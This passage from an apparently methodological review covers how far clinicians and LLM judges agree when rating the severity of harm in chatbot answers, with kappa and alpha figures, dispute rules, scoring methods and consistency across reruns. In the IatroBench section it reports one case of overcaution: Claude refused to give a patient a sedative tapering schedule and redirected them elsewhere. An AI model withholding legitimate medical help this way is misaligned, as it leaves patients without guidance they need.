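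The researchers suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk and disagreed about how directive an AI should be, and the interviews make this plausible. If an answer gave a suicidal user a crisis-line number and little else, psychiatrist A might pass it because it does no direct harm, while B might fail it because the user may close the chat and not try again. C might object that nobody knows whether this user can reach help. The psychiatrists also had to picture the user for themselves, and B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

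The evidence that the psychiatrists have different philosophies is weaker for severity than for boundaries. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was noise. The direction of the harm scale is also unclear. The printed rubric gives a 5 to answers with "no foreseeable harm", but the researchers take Psychiatrist C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C was the most lenient of the three on harm and the strictest on boundaries, which fits less well with the idea that C was consistently demanding.

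### Higher agreement on medical decisions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher agreement. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 cases adapted from real questions that doctors sent to specialists, with 4,249 possible actions such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

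The nine-point scale measures both whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms and how bad a mistake would be. Ratings of 9, 8 and 7 mean that omitting the action could cause severe, moderate and mild harm, respectively. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 stand for severe, moderate and mild harm from taking it, and 4 to 6 are for uncertain cases. Each action received three ratings, which were within one point of each other for 84% of actions and within two points for 95.5%. These figures cover appropriate and inappropriate actions, so they seem to leave out the uncertain ones.

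This is good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on severity. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are within two points of each other, but they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. With ratings of 8, 8 and 9, which Wu and colleagues call near-perfect agreement, only one physician has rated the harm severe. If three physicians agreed that an action was right and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, they would be within two points every time and within one point 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues call judgments of severe harm "inherently noisy". They count a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise move it down one level.

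NOHARM takes its definitions of harm from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose scale has five levels:

| Level | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no need for treatment |
| Mild | Symptoms with little or brief loss of function, needing at most minor treatment or extra observation |
| Moderate | More than minor treatment, a longer hospital stay, or lasting harm |
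| Severe | Life-saving or other major treatment, shortened life expectancy, or major lasting harm |
| Death | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward |

On this scale, the man who spent a week in hospital and recovered fully suffered moderate harm, unless he needed life-saving or other major treatment. The scale makes his case easier to grade, but it doesn't settle whether a rule about "serious" harm should start at moderate or severe harm. The line between lasting harm and "major" lasting harm is also vague.

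*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the same scale. Two clinicians independently graded 114 of the study's 259 deliberately poor next steps for patients and chose the same level for 78.1% of those 114. Cohen's kappa was 0.716. With partial credit for grades that were close, it rose to 0.805 or 0.881, depending on how the researchers gave the credit, so most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

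Studies of medical errors have found similar agreement. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists graded the potential severity of prescribing errors in a children's hospital. They trained by classifying the same records and discussing their differences, and the most experienced pharmacist served as the reference. The lowest kappa was 0.76 after training and 1.0 a year later. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers graded the harm described in 101 reports from patients' complaints, and their weighted kappa was 0.63.

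People using the same scale can still split between two levels. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 131 nurses rated an allergic reaction to a contrast agent as moderate harm and 115 rated it as severe. They disagreed more widely about a mislabelled specimen, which 110 rated as moderate harm and 103 as a "sentinel event", the gravest category. That may be because a wrong label can lead to anything from a repeat test to the wrong operation.

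### Why the figures differ

Raw agreement can be higher where chance-corrected agreement is lower. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. The GPs and the study team agreed in only 69% of 335 cases, yet kappa was higher, at 0.37.

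OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a model's response to a user in distress was desirable, which is a different judgment from how severe a harm is. It gives only raw agreement, and how much agreement would be expected by chance depends on how often the clinicians chose each label. Kappa would be 0.42–0.54 if they called half the responses undesirable, but only 0.09–0.28 if they called 80% undesirable.

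The chance-corrected figures also differ widely, so counting methods can't explain all of the variation. The task seems to matter a lot. The clinicians who graded poor next steps had the full case record, so they knew what was wrong with the patient and could work out what each mistake would do. The psychiatrists had one message from a fictional stranger and had to guess how that person would react. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, reviewers of AI answers about bone stress injuries also agreed less about potential harm than about any other quality they rated.

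Written descriptions of each level aren't enough to produce agreement, since the psychiatrists also had them. Their scale described a 3, for example, as reversible or limited harm. Agreement may depend more on whether raters can check the description against something in front of them.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, and shows that clinicians can agree more closely about suicide. Six clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three of them rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. All three agreed on 74.7% of the ratings, and alpha was 0.77.

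These clinicians used a form with 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a crisis line. One serious failure was enough for a rating of "high potential for harm". Much of the severity judgment was therefore built into the form, and the clinicians mostly had to agree on what the chatbot had done. The one-failure rule may explain why the most common dispute was between the best rating and the worst, since a single item could move a conversation from one to the other. The clinicians also had the same employer and received feedback after every 30 conversations, which may have helped them agree.

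A more varied group agreed less. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten clinicians from different specialties and workplaces to review 30 simulated chats with teenagers. Three clinicians reviewed each chat, judging which of the written safety criteria applied and whether the chatbot had met them. Alpha was 0.55, and some disagreements remained after two rounds of discussion. The clinicians found it hard to tell partial failures from complete ones, and they disagreed about when asking a teenager about risks might introduce new worries.

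| Source | What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Severity of potential harm from a chatbot's answer | Not given | Alpha −0.001 |
| *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* | Whether avoidable harm occurred | 92.9% | Kappa 0.12 |
| Mock and colleagues | Whether a chatbot met safety criteria | Not given | Alpha 0.55 |
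| *Getting the whole story* | Level of harm in patients' complaints | Not given | Weighted kappa 0.63 |
| *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* | WHO harm level of a poor medical decision | 78.1% | Kappa 0.716 |
| *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* | Severity of prescribing errors | Not given | Kappa 0.76 or more |
| Bentley and colleagues | A chatbot's handling of suicide risk | 74.7% unanimous | Alpha 0.77 |
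| OpenAI | Whether a response was desirable | 71–77% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues | Appropriateness and harm of a medical action | 84% within one point | Not given |

The rows give a rough idea of how much agreement a tester can expect, but they can't be ranked because the scales, the mix of cases and the statistics all differ. Trained clinicians who grade concrete medical mistakes on a defined scale can reach a kappa of 0.7 or more. Their agreement may be close to chance when they have to predict how an unknown person will react to a chatbot's answer.

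### Choosing the experts

Three raters per case is common, but it is too few to identify the borderline cases. If half of all doctors would call a case serious, three randomly chosen doctors will all give the same verdict 25% of the time, so a tester who treats unanimous cases as clear will misclassify a quarter of such cases. With five doctors the figure is about 6%, and with nine it is 0.4%. A sensible plan is to start with three raters for every case, then add more at the severity levels where verdicts begin to change.

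More raters also make average scores more reliable. The average of the three psychiatrists' severity scores had an ICC of 0.406, compared with 0.186 for a single psychiatrist. If additional psychiatrists rated similarly, the standard formula predicts that an average of seven psychiatrists' scores would reach 0.60 and an average of 14 would reach 0.75. Averaging doesn't make the psychiatrists agree, though, and Jafari and colleagues object that the average may match nobody's standard. That is a good reason to report the spread of scores as well.

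It is less clear which experts to choose. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met written medical criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Those judging within their own specialty were no more likely to agree, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged. In Bentley and colleagues' study, each panel of three had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. The psychologist was outvoted in only seven of 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 expected by chance. This may reflect the psychologists' training, but the study had only two psychologists.

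A panel from one workplace may agree because its members share local habits. *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* used three senior neonatologists from three other hospitals, none of whom had helped write the local guidelines. That seems wise if the threshold is meant to apply widely. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and carers may have different standards from clinicians, and a patient may well know better than a doctor how bad it is to lose the sense of smell.

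Replacing unusually strict or lenient raters may not help much. In the HealthBench data, differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Giving raters fuller information looks more promising, though it won't remove most disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5, but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself made no difference to the odds.

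### Whether to discuss cases first

The pharmacists' results suggest that discussion can bring raters to a common standard. But the pharmacists were converging on one experienced colleague's judgment, so their perfect kappa a year later doesn't show that their shared threshold was correct. Jafari and colleagues limited their joint session to 90 minutes partly because longer discussion might produce conformity rather than independent judgment.

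Discussion before rating is most useful for clarifying what the scale means, such as whether "harm" refers to what happened or what could have happened. Raters can do this with practice cases that aren't in the test, and should then rate the real cases alone. If they discuss the real cases afterwards, the tester should keep the ratings from before and after the discussion. Suppose two doctors disagree about the week in hospital, and one changes her mind on learning that the man's heart had stopped. The case description was incomplete, and the tester can add the missing fact. If both doctors know all the facts and still disagree, the case is probably borderline.

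### How the rule for disputes moves the threshold

Researchers often need a single label for each case, and the rule they use to get it can greatly change the threshold. For example, three doctors might each be perfectly consistent in judging hospital stays for the same illness with full recovery, but one calls a stay serious from three nights, another from six and the third from ten. Two more doctors then join them, with thresholds of two and 14 nights.

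| Rule for calling a stay serious | Threshold with three doctors | Threshold with five doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one doctor is enough (the worse label wins) | 3 nights | 2 nights |
| Majority | 6 nights | 6 nights |
| At least 70% | 10 nights | 10 nights |
| Unanimity | 10 nights | 14 nights |

The man's seven nights count as serious under the first two rules but not under the others, even though the doctors' individual judgments are the same. The result also depends on the number of doctors. Under majority rule, adding doctors makes the panel's threshold a better estimate of the typical doctor's. Under unanimity, adding a doctor can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, and when the worse label wins, it can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged.

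The same shift appears if the doctors are a random sample from a profession that disagrees. These are the chances that a panel of three will label a case serious:

| Share of the profession that calls it serious | Worse label wins | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |

A case that divides the profession evenly is seven times as likely to count as serious if the worse label wins as it is under unanimity. In effect, the share of the profession needed to count a case as serious falls from half to about 21% if the worse label wins, and rises to about 79% under unanimity.

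Published studies use rules from both ends of this table. Wu and colleagues require unanimity for severe harm in NOHARM, while *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* uses the more severe of two labels. If two physicians rate a harm as severe and a third rates it as moderate, it is moderate under NOHARM's rule and severe under the other. The two studies' counts of severe harm are therefore not directly comparable, even though both use WHO definitions.

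Taking the worse label also applies a slightly different standard to cases with a second rater, because a second rating can raise a label but never lower it. The two clinicians disagreed on about 25 of the 114 next steps they both graded, and each of those received the higher level. The other 145 had only one rater. If a second clinician had graded them, disagreed equally often, and given the higher level in half of those disagreements, about 16 of the 145 would have moved up.

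Other rules for settling on a rating hide the disagreement between experts. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, two pharmacists discussed any difference in their severity scores until they agreed, and consulted a third if they couldn't. This gives every case a label but doesn't show which cases the pharmacists first disagreed on. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, the researchers merged eight answer options into four and counted a case as having consensus when at least 70% of experts gave the same rating. Merging levels raises agreement but removes distinctions that a severity threshold may depend on.

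The neonatologists' study used majority rule and dropped errors from the main analysis when all three experts chose different levels. That may be reasonable for estimating how common severe errors are, but it would remove some of the most informative cases from a test of a severity threshold.

For most tests, it is best to keep every expert's verdict and apply different rules for different purposes. Unanimous verdicts from a large enough panel can provide the clear cases at both ends of the ladder. Testers can place the panel's threshold at the point where half the experts say "serious". When experts disagree, using the more severe label suits a safety screen in which missing a serious harm is much worse than a false alarm, as long as the tester says that the screen is deliberately stricter than the typical expert.

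## Comparing a model with experts who disagree

Suppose ten doctors read about the man who spent a week in hospital, and six call the harm serious. They then read about a patient with permanent paralysis, and all ten call that harm serious. A tester who keeps only the majority label records both as "serious". A model that answers "not serious" to both loses a point each time, although four of the ten doctors agreed with its first answer and none agreed with its second.

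Majority labels also depend on who is on the panel. If 55% of doctors would call a case serious, two panels of three randomly chosen doctors will produce opposite labels about 49% of the time. On such cases, a model's error rate depends more on which doctors were chosen than on how the model judges harm.

### Asking for every defensible answer

A case has rating indeterminacy when more than one rating of it is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for testing LLM judges on such cases. The tester has to decide how to question the experts, how to combine their answers, and how to score the model against the result.

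Most studies use forced choice, in which each expert picks one answer. The alternative is a response set, in which the expert marks every answer that seems reasonable. A doctor who thinks a week in hospital could reasonably count as either serious or not serious must still pick one under forced choice, and may choose out of habit or caution. The same applies to a model. If such doctors usually pick "not serious" and the model usually picks "serious", a forced-choice test will show disagreement even though both would mark the same two answers as reasonable.

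Two invented cases show what information each way of combining answers preserves. In case X, six doctors accept only "serious" and four accept only "not serious". In case Y, two doctors accept only "serious" and eight accept either answer. When forced to choose, half of those eight pick "serious", so both cases end with six votes for "serious" and four for "not serious".

| How the tester combines the answers | Case X | Case Y |
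|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Serious | Serious |
| Share choosing each answer | 60% serious, 40% not | 60% serious, 40% not |
| Share accepting each answer | 60% serious, 40% not | 100% serious, 80% not |
| Answers that at least half accept | Serious | Both |

Forced choices can't distinguish X from Y, however many doctors take part. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. The only solution is to give experts another option, such as "maybe", and ask them to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

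The choice of score depends on how the tester combined the experts' answers. With majority labels, the usual score is the hit rate, which is how often the model gives the majority's answer. With accepted answers, the score is coverage, which is how often the model gives a verdict that enough experts accept. Under coverage, "not serious" is wrong for X and right for Y. With shares, the tester can compare percentages using squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Squared error is easier to use because the divergence can be infinite if a model gives 0% to an answer that some expert chose. Guerdan and colleagues also prove that two scores can rank the same pair of judges in opposite orders unless one score always rises with the other.

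Their best-known result is that common practice can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best one available. Five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments, and the researchers picked the model with the highest hit rate. They then measured how often each model and the human raters would make the same decision about whether to block a comment. But the dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many of the raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. The result depends heavily on that assumption:

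| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Same decision as raters: judge with the highest hit rate | Same decision as raters: best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The 34% figure matches the table's row for 30%. At 40%, the judge with the highest hit rate did 58% worse than the best one. When the true share was 20% or less, following common practice led to the best judge. At 0%, selecting by squared error on response sets did far worse, leading to a model that matched the raters' decisions only 6% of the time. The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports a largest shortfall of 31%. These results are a good reason to collect response sets from experts instead of guessing them afterwards.

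The number of experts also matters. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, using three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than switching to a better score did. With a single rating, the decision to allow or block an item differed from the whole population's decision 30% of the time. One rating with a "maybe" option was as useful as three without it.

With response sets, almost any model will score well on coverage if most doctors politely accept both answers on most cases. A tester can guard against this by making each doctor choose an answer to "Is this harm serious?" and then asking "Could a careful colleague defend the other answer?" to see how firmly the doctor holds that choice.

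### Scoring a model's probability

A model can also output the probability that an expert will call a case serious. Suppose six of ten experts call a case serious, model A outputs 100%, and model B outputs 60%. Both probabilities are above 50%, so majority scoring counts both as correct and doesn't distinguish between them.

Squared error can. The tester imagines drawing one of the ten experts at random, counts that expert's verdict as 1 for "serious" and 0 for "not serious", and squares the difference from the model's probability. Model A has no error with six of the experts and an error of 1 with the other four, so its expected squared error is 0.40. For model B, it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. In general, if a share p of experts say "serious" and the model states q,

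expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part, which is 0.24 here, comes from the experts' disagreement, and no model can reduce it. The second part is the model's own error, which is 0.16 for A and zero for B.

Absolute error, which leaves out the squaring, would give the wrong result here. It is 0.40 for A and 0.48 for B, so it rewards exaggeration. A tester who wants accurate probabilities should use squared error or another score that is best, on average, when the model's probability equals the true share.

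Model C answers only "serious" or "not serious". It answers "serious" in 60% of runs and "not serious" in the other 40%, so over many runs its answers match the experts' split as well as B's stated 60% does. B is calibrated on this case, but C is unreliable because its verdict changes from run to run.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Always 100% | Always 60% | "Serious" in 60% of runs |
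| Expected squared error of one run | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Chance that two runs give the same verdict (cutoff at 50%) | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Model B always gives two patients with identical cases the same verdict, and an operator can raise its cutoff from 50% to 70% if it flags too many cases. Model C's verdict on the same case can change from run to run. Guerdan and colleagues estimate a judge's probabilities by sampling it repeatedly, which would make B and C look the same. Repeated sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion, but a test of consistency should also score single runs.

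One case can't show that a model is calibrated, because ten experts are too few to estimate a share precisely. If six of ten say "serious", the true share in the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The tester has to collect many cases for which the model gives "serious" a probability of about 60%, then check whether experts say "serious" about 60% of the time across those cases.

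Calibration isn't enough either. Suppose that 90% of experts call the harm serious in half of the cases, and 10% do in the other half. A model that gives 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the two groups apart. Its expected squared error against a randomly chosen expert's judgment is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that gives the right share each time.

### A fair human baseline

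Many studies take the average or median of the experts' scores, measure how well a model agrees with it, and compare that figure with how well the experts agree with one another. This favours the model, because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores. Suppose any two doctors' severity scores have a correlation of 0.40. One doctor's scores will then have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of eight other doctors' scores. A model exactly as good as a ninth doctor would also score 0.58, and would wrongly seem much better than the doctors, whose correlation with one another is only 0.40.

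He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much this matters. They reanalysed three studies in which people and AI models had rated summaries of computer code, the readability of code, and commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Their fairer baseline holds out one human rater at a time and compares that person's ratings with the median of the others. These are some of the results for the best judge in each original study, using Krippendorff's alpha:

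| What people and models rated | Judge with pooled label | Humans with one another | Held-out human with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well commit messages explain why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, for contested messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Content of summaries of Python code | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The judge's apparent lead over the humans in the first three rows mostly disappears against the held-out human. The judge falls behind in two of those rows, though not by a statistically significant amount, and its lead on contested messages shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, a remaining lead that may be due to chance.

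The comparison on contested items is still biased, because the researchers identified those items by the raters' own disagreement. This selects the items on which these particular raters were noisiest, which lowers their agreement but not the judge's. To measure the effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place. On contested code summaries, this rater "beat" the other humans by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries, so its lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

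Testers can avoid the problem by using one group of experts to find the borderline cases and comparing the model with another group. When He and colleagues did this with the six people who had rated the commit messages, GPT-4's lead on the contested ones fell to 0.03.

Disagreement between humans also doesn't explain all of an AI judge's errors. On summaries that all three raters gave the same content score, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with them was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python.

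Newer models didn't do consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each improved on the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. The researchers reused prompts that the earlier studies had chosen for older models, which may have limited the newer models' performance.

All these data come from software tasks, in which people rated qualities such as clarity rather than harm. The statistical problems would affect any pooled ratings, including severity ratings, but their size may differ.

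### Judges against physicians in IatroBench

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios in which too much caution can itself be harmful. In one, a patient has ten days of a sedative left and no doctor who will prescribe more, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3,600 answers from six models on a 0 to 4 scale of "omission harm", based on how much they left out that the patient needed.

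Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 of the answers with the same rubric. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.571 with Gringras and 0.745 with the other physician, while the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.578. This comparison is fair by He and colleagues' standard because it compares the judge with one physician at a time instead of with a pooled label. The results suggest that the judge applied the rubric about as consistently as a physician would. But most of the scores were 0 or 1, so the test provides little evidence about severe omissions.

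The result also doesn't carry over to other judges. Three more models each scored about 350 of the answers with the same rubric:

| Judge | Kappa with Gemini 3 Flash | Average score compared with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | Less than 0.01 apart |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.31 higher |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 higher |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score about half the time and were within one point of each other 99% of the time. Since Claude's average was half a point higher, it must have given the higher score in nearly every disagreement. The disagreements therefore look more like a difference in where the two models set their thresholds than random noise. This difference also affected the study's main finding, that models withhold more from patients than from doctors. The three extra judges' estimates of the gap between patients and doctors ranged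 from 0.07 to 0.30 points.

Agreement with physicians doesn't show that the rubric is right, either. In a separate evaluation, Claude worked through a physician's checklist of actions that each answer should include. Claude found some omission harm in 551 answers, and Gemini 3 Flash had scored 477 of those as 0. Kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.014. The two models used different scoring methods, so this figure doesn't measure how far judges disagree when they apply the same standard.

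The main difference is that the rubric caps the score at 1 if an answer offers the patient at least one concrete step, while the checklist has no such cap. Claude refused to give the patient with the sedative a schedule and suggested other places to get help. The checklist method scored these answers 2 on average, while Gemini 3 Flash and both physicians, using the rubric, scored one such refusal 0. If the rubric is too lenient, a judge and an expert who both follow it will agree but miss the harm.

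### High agreement and low kappa in MHSafeEval

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested AI counsellors in simulated conversations designed to draw out harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini graded severity from 1 to 5. To check it, two experts independently judged whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful. The model agreed with them on 77.9–86.8% of these dialogues, depending on whether it was compared with one expert, the other, or both combined, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39.

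The published precision and recall make it possible to work out why:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a clear verdict | 91 | 90 |
| Dialogues the expert called harmful | 82 | 67 |
| Agreement with the model | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Agreement if the model had called everything harmful | 90.1% | 74.4% |
| Harmless dialogues that the model also called harmless | 4 of 9 | 9 of 23 |

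GPT-4o-mini recognised over 90% of the dialogues that each expert called harmful, but it also called more than half of the harmless ones harmful. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with expert A more often than the model did.

The researchers' cutoff may be part of the reason. They counted any score of 2 or more as a clinically significant failure, although the model's instructions describe a 2 as "minimal concern". Their main result is that between 91% and almost 100% of conversations ended in harm, depending on the AI counsellor, but a judge with such a low threshold would produce a high rate even if many of the conversations were harmless. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the experts gave only a few dozen "not harmful" verdicts, but a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41–62% of replies.

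### When averaging several models helps

Single judges are noisy and differ in strictness, so a tester might average several. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StereoTales* with 1,580 associations from AI-written stories, such as Jewish characters working in finance. They asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. About eight people rated each one. The 23 models that had written the stories then rated the same associations, three times each. The models' average ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.64.

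How much averaging helps depends on how similar the models are. If each model's scores have a correlation of r with the experts' scores and ρ (rho) with every other model's, the average of k models has a correlation with the experts of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For models that each reach 0.50 alone, this gives:

| Correlation between models | 1 model | 3 models | 23 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
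| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When models make mostly separate errors, even three are much better than one. When they make the same errors, adding more achieves almost nothing.

The models in StereoTales shared errors. Compared with the human raters, they underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and overrated the harm of those about gender. The average differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but they followed a similar pattern in models from American, European and Chinese developers. Averaging the models' ratings can't remove an error that nearly every model makes. The models also disagreed with one another less than the people did, so a tester might mistake their shared bias for a clear answer. About 90% of the human panel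 was white, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn that comparing the models with a different panel might reveal different errors.

Averaging can also move a threshold that was already in the right place. In IatroBench, Gemini 3 Flash's average score was close to both physicians'. Including the three other judges would have raised the average by about 0.2 points, away from the physicians' scores. The two Gemini models agreed so closely that the second would have added little information.

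Several copies of one model are even less independent. He and colleagues tested two methods in which several AI agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, combined their ratings. Both methods were much better at rating code readability than the three stronger models working alone, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46 compared with 0.17–0.19. But they were much worse at rating how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, with alphas of 0.37 and −0.04 compared with 0.60–0.64.

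A panel of models is most useful when its members come from different developers and experts have checked each one separately. A single correlation won't reveal a shared bias. To find one, the tester can subtract the experts' average score from the panel's for each type of harm. If the panel scores financial harms a point too low and physical injuries a point too high, the errors cancel in the overall average but show up in the separate figures.

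## Testing whether the threshold moves between contexts

A week in hospital is the same harm whether a model reads about it in English or in Hindi, and whether or not the report opens with an apology. To find out if a model's threshold stays put, a tester holds the harm fixed, changes one other thing at a time, and counts how many verdicts reverse. The tester also has to change the harm itself, to check that the verdict moves when it should. For the man who followed a chatbot's bad advice about his heart medicine, the plan might look like this:

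| What changes | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same prompt again | No |
| Wording | "A week in hospital" becomes "seven days as an inpatient" | No |
| Language | The case in Hindi | No |
| Tone | The report opens with an apology | No |
| Order | The recovery comes before the hospital stay | No |
| Surroundings | The case sits among 50 trivial complaints | No |
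| A fact about the harm | He can't climb stairs again | Yes, towards "serious" |
| A fact about the harm | He stayed one night, not seven | Yes, towards "not serious" |
| The written standard | "Serious" now requires lasting injury | Yes, towards "not serious" |

The unchanged rerun gives the baseline flip rate for all the other rows. For a judge whose threshold is at level 5 of a ten-level ladder, with s = 0.8 as in the earlier example, two single runs of the same prompts will disagree on about 16% of the cases. If rewording also reverses 16% of the verdicts, it has had no visible effect.

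It can be hard to tell whether a change is neutral. Making the patient 80 years old instead of 40 adds no injury, but Anthropic tells Claude to consider how vulnerable people are, so a stricter verdict could be right. Testers should decide how each change ought to affect the verdict before they see the results. They can also show both versions to experts, and if the experts' verdicts differ too, the change wasn't neutral.

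### Running the same case again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open-weight models the same prompts three times with identical settings. The tasks concerned the quality of text, not harm. When the models answered yes or no to whether a summary contradicted its source article, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha fell to between 0.27 and 0.56. Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% of the pairs.

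Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Switching off random sampling, so that a model always gives its most likely answer, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. That drop was no bigger than the usual variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that switching off sampling hurts performance. A better reason to keep sampling on is that switching it off hides the noise near the threshold, as noted earlier.

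Switching off sampling doesn't always make runs identical, either. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models from 2023 and 2024 compare the safety of chatbot answers at temperature zero. Between reruns, 0% to 5.7% of each model's choices changed, with GPT-4 Turbo the least consistent. Tiny differences in how servers run the computation can change a choice when two options are almost tied.

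Newer judges appear far more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used the same chatbot conversations as Haldar and Hockenmaier and reported an alpha between runs of 0.98 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.93 for GPT-5.4. But Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model that scored 0.27 in *Rating Roulette*, scored 0.95 here. Much of the improvement must therefore come from differences in prompts or settings. Because a consistency figure applies to a model and its set-up together, a tester can't rely on one from a paper that used a different set-up.

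An average can also hide which cases produce the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated comparisons on 29 questions with two judges. Many questions never produced a reversal, but eight per judge did so more than 20% of the time, and a few did so nearly half the time. The threshold model predicts this pattern, since only judgments near the boundary should change between runs. Testers should report rerun results for each case, and can use them to find the cases where a second opinion is worth getting.

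### Paraphrase and translation

The most detailed test of rewording on safety questions is by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They collected 300 prompts asking for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether to give someone a credit card, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. GPT-4o mini answered them all. The researchers then translated every prompt and answer from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and reworded each advice answer in ten ways.

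Six models judged each answer on six yes/no questions, including whether it was safe. These are the results for safety, with raw agreement between versions of the same answer followed by alpha in brackets:

| Judge | Advice in six languages | Reworded advice | Violence in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% (0.46) | 77.9% (0.34) | 94.7% (0.80) |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% (undefined) | 98.9% (0.13) | 84.6% (0.50) |
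| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.65) | 93.8% (0.76) |
| Command A | 98.7% (0.09) | 98.4% (0.08) | 94.6% (0.37) |
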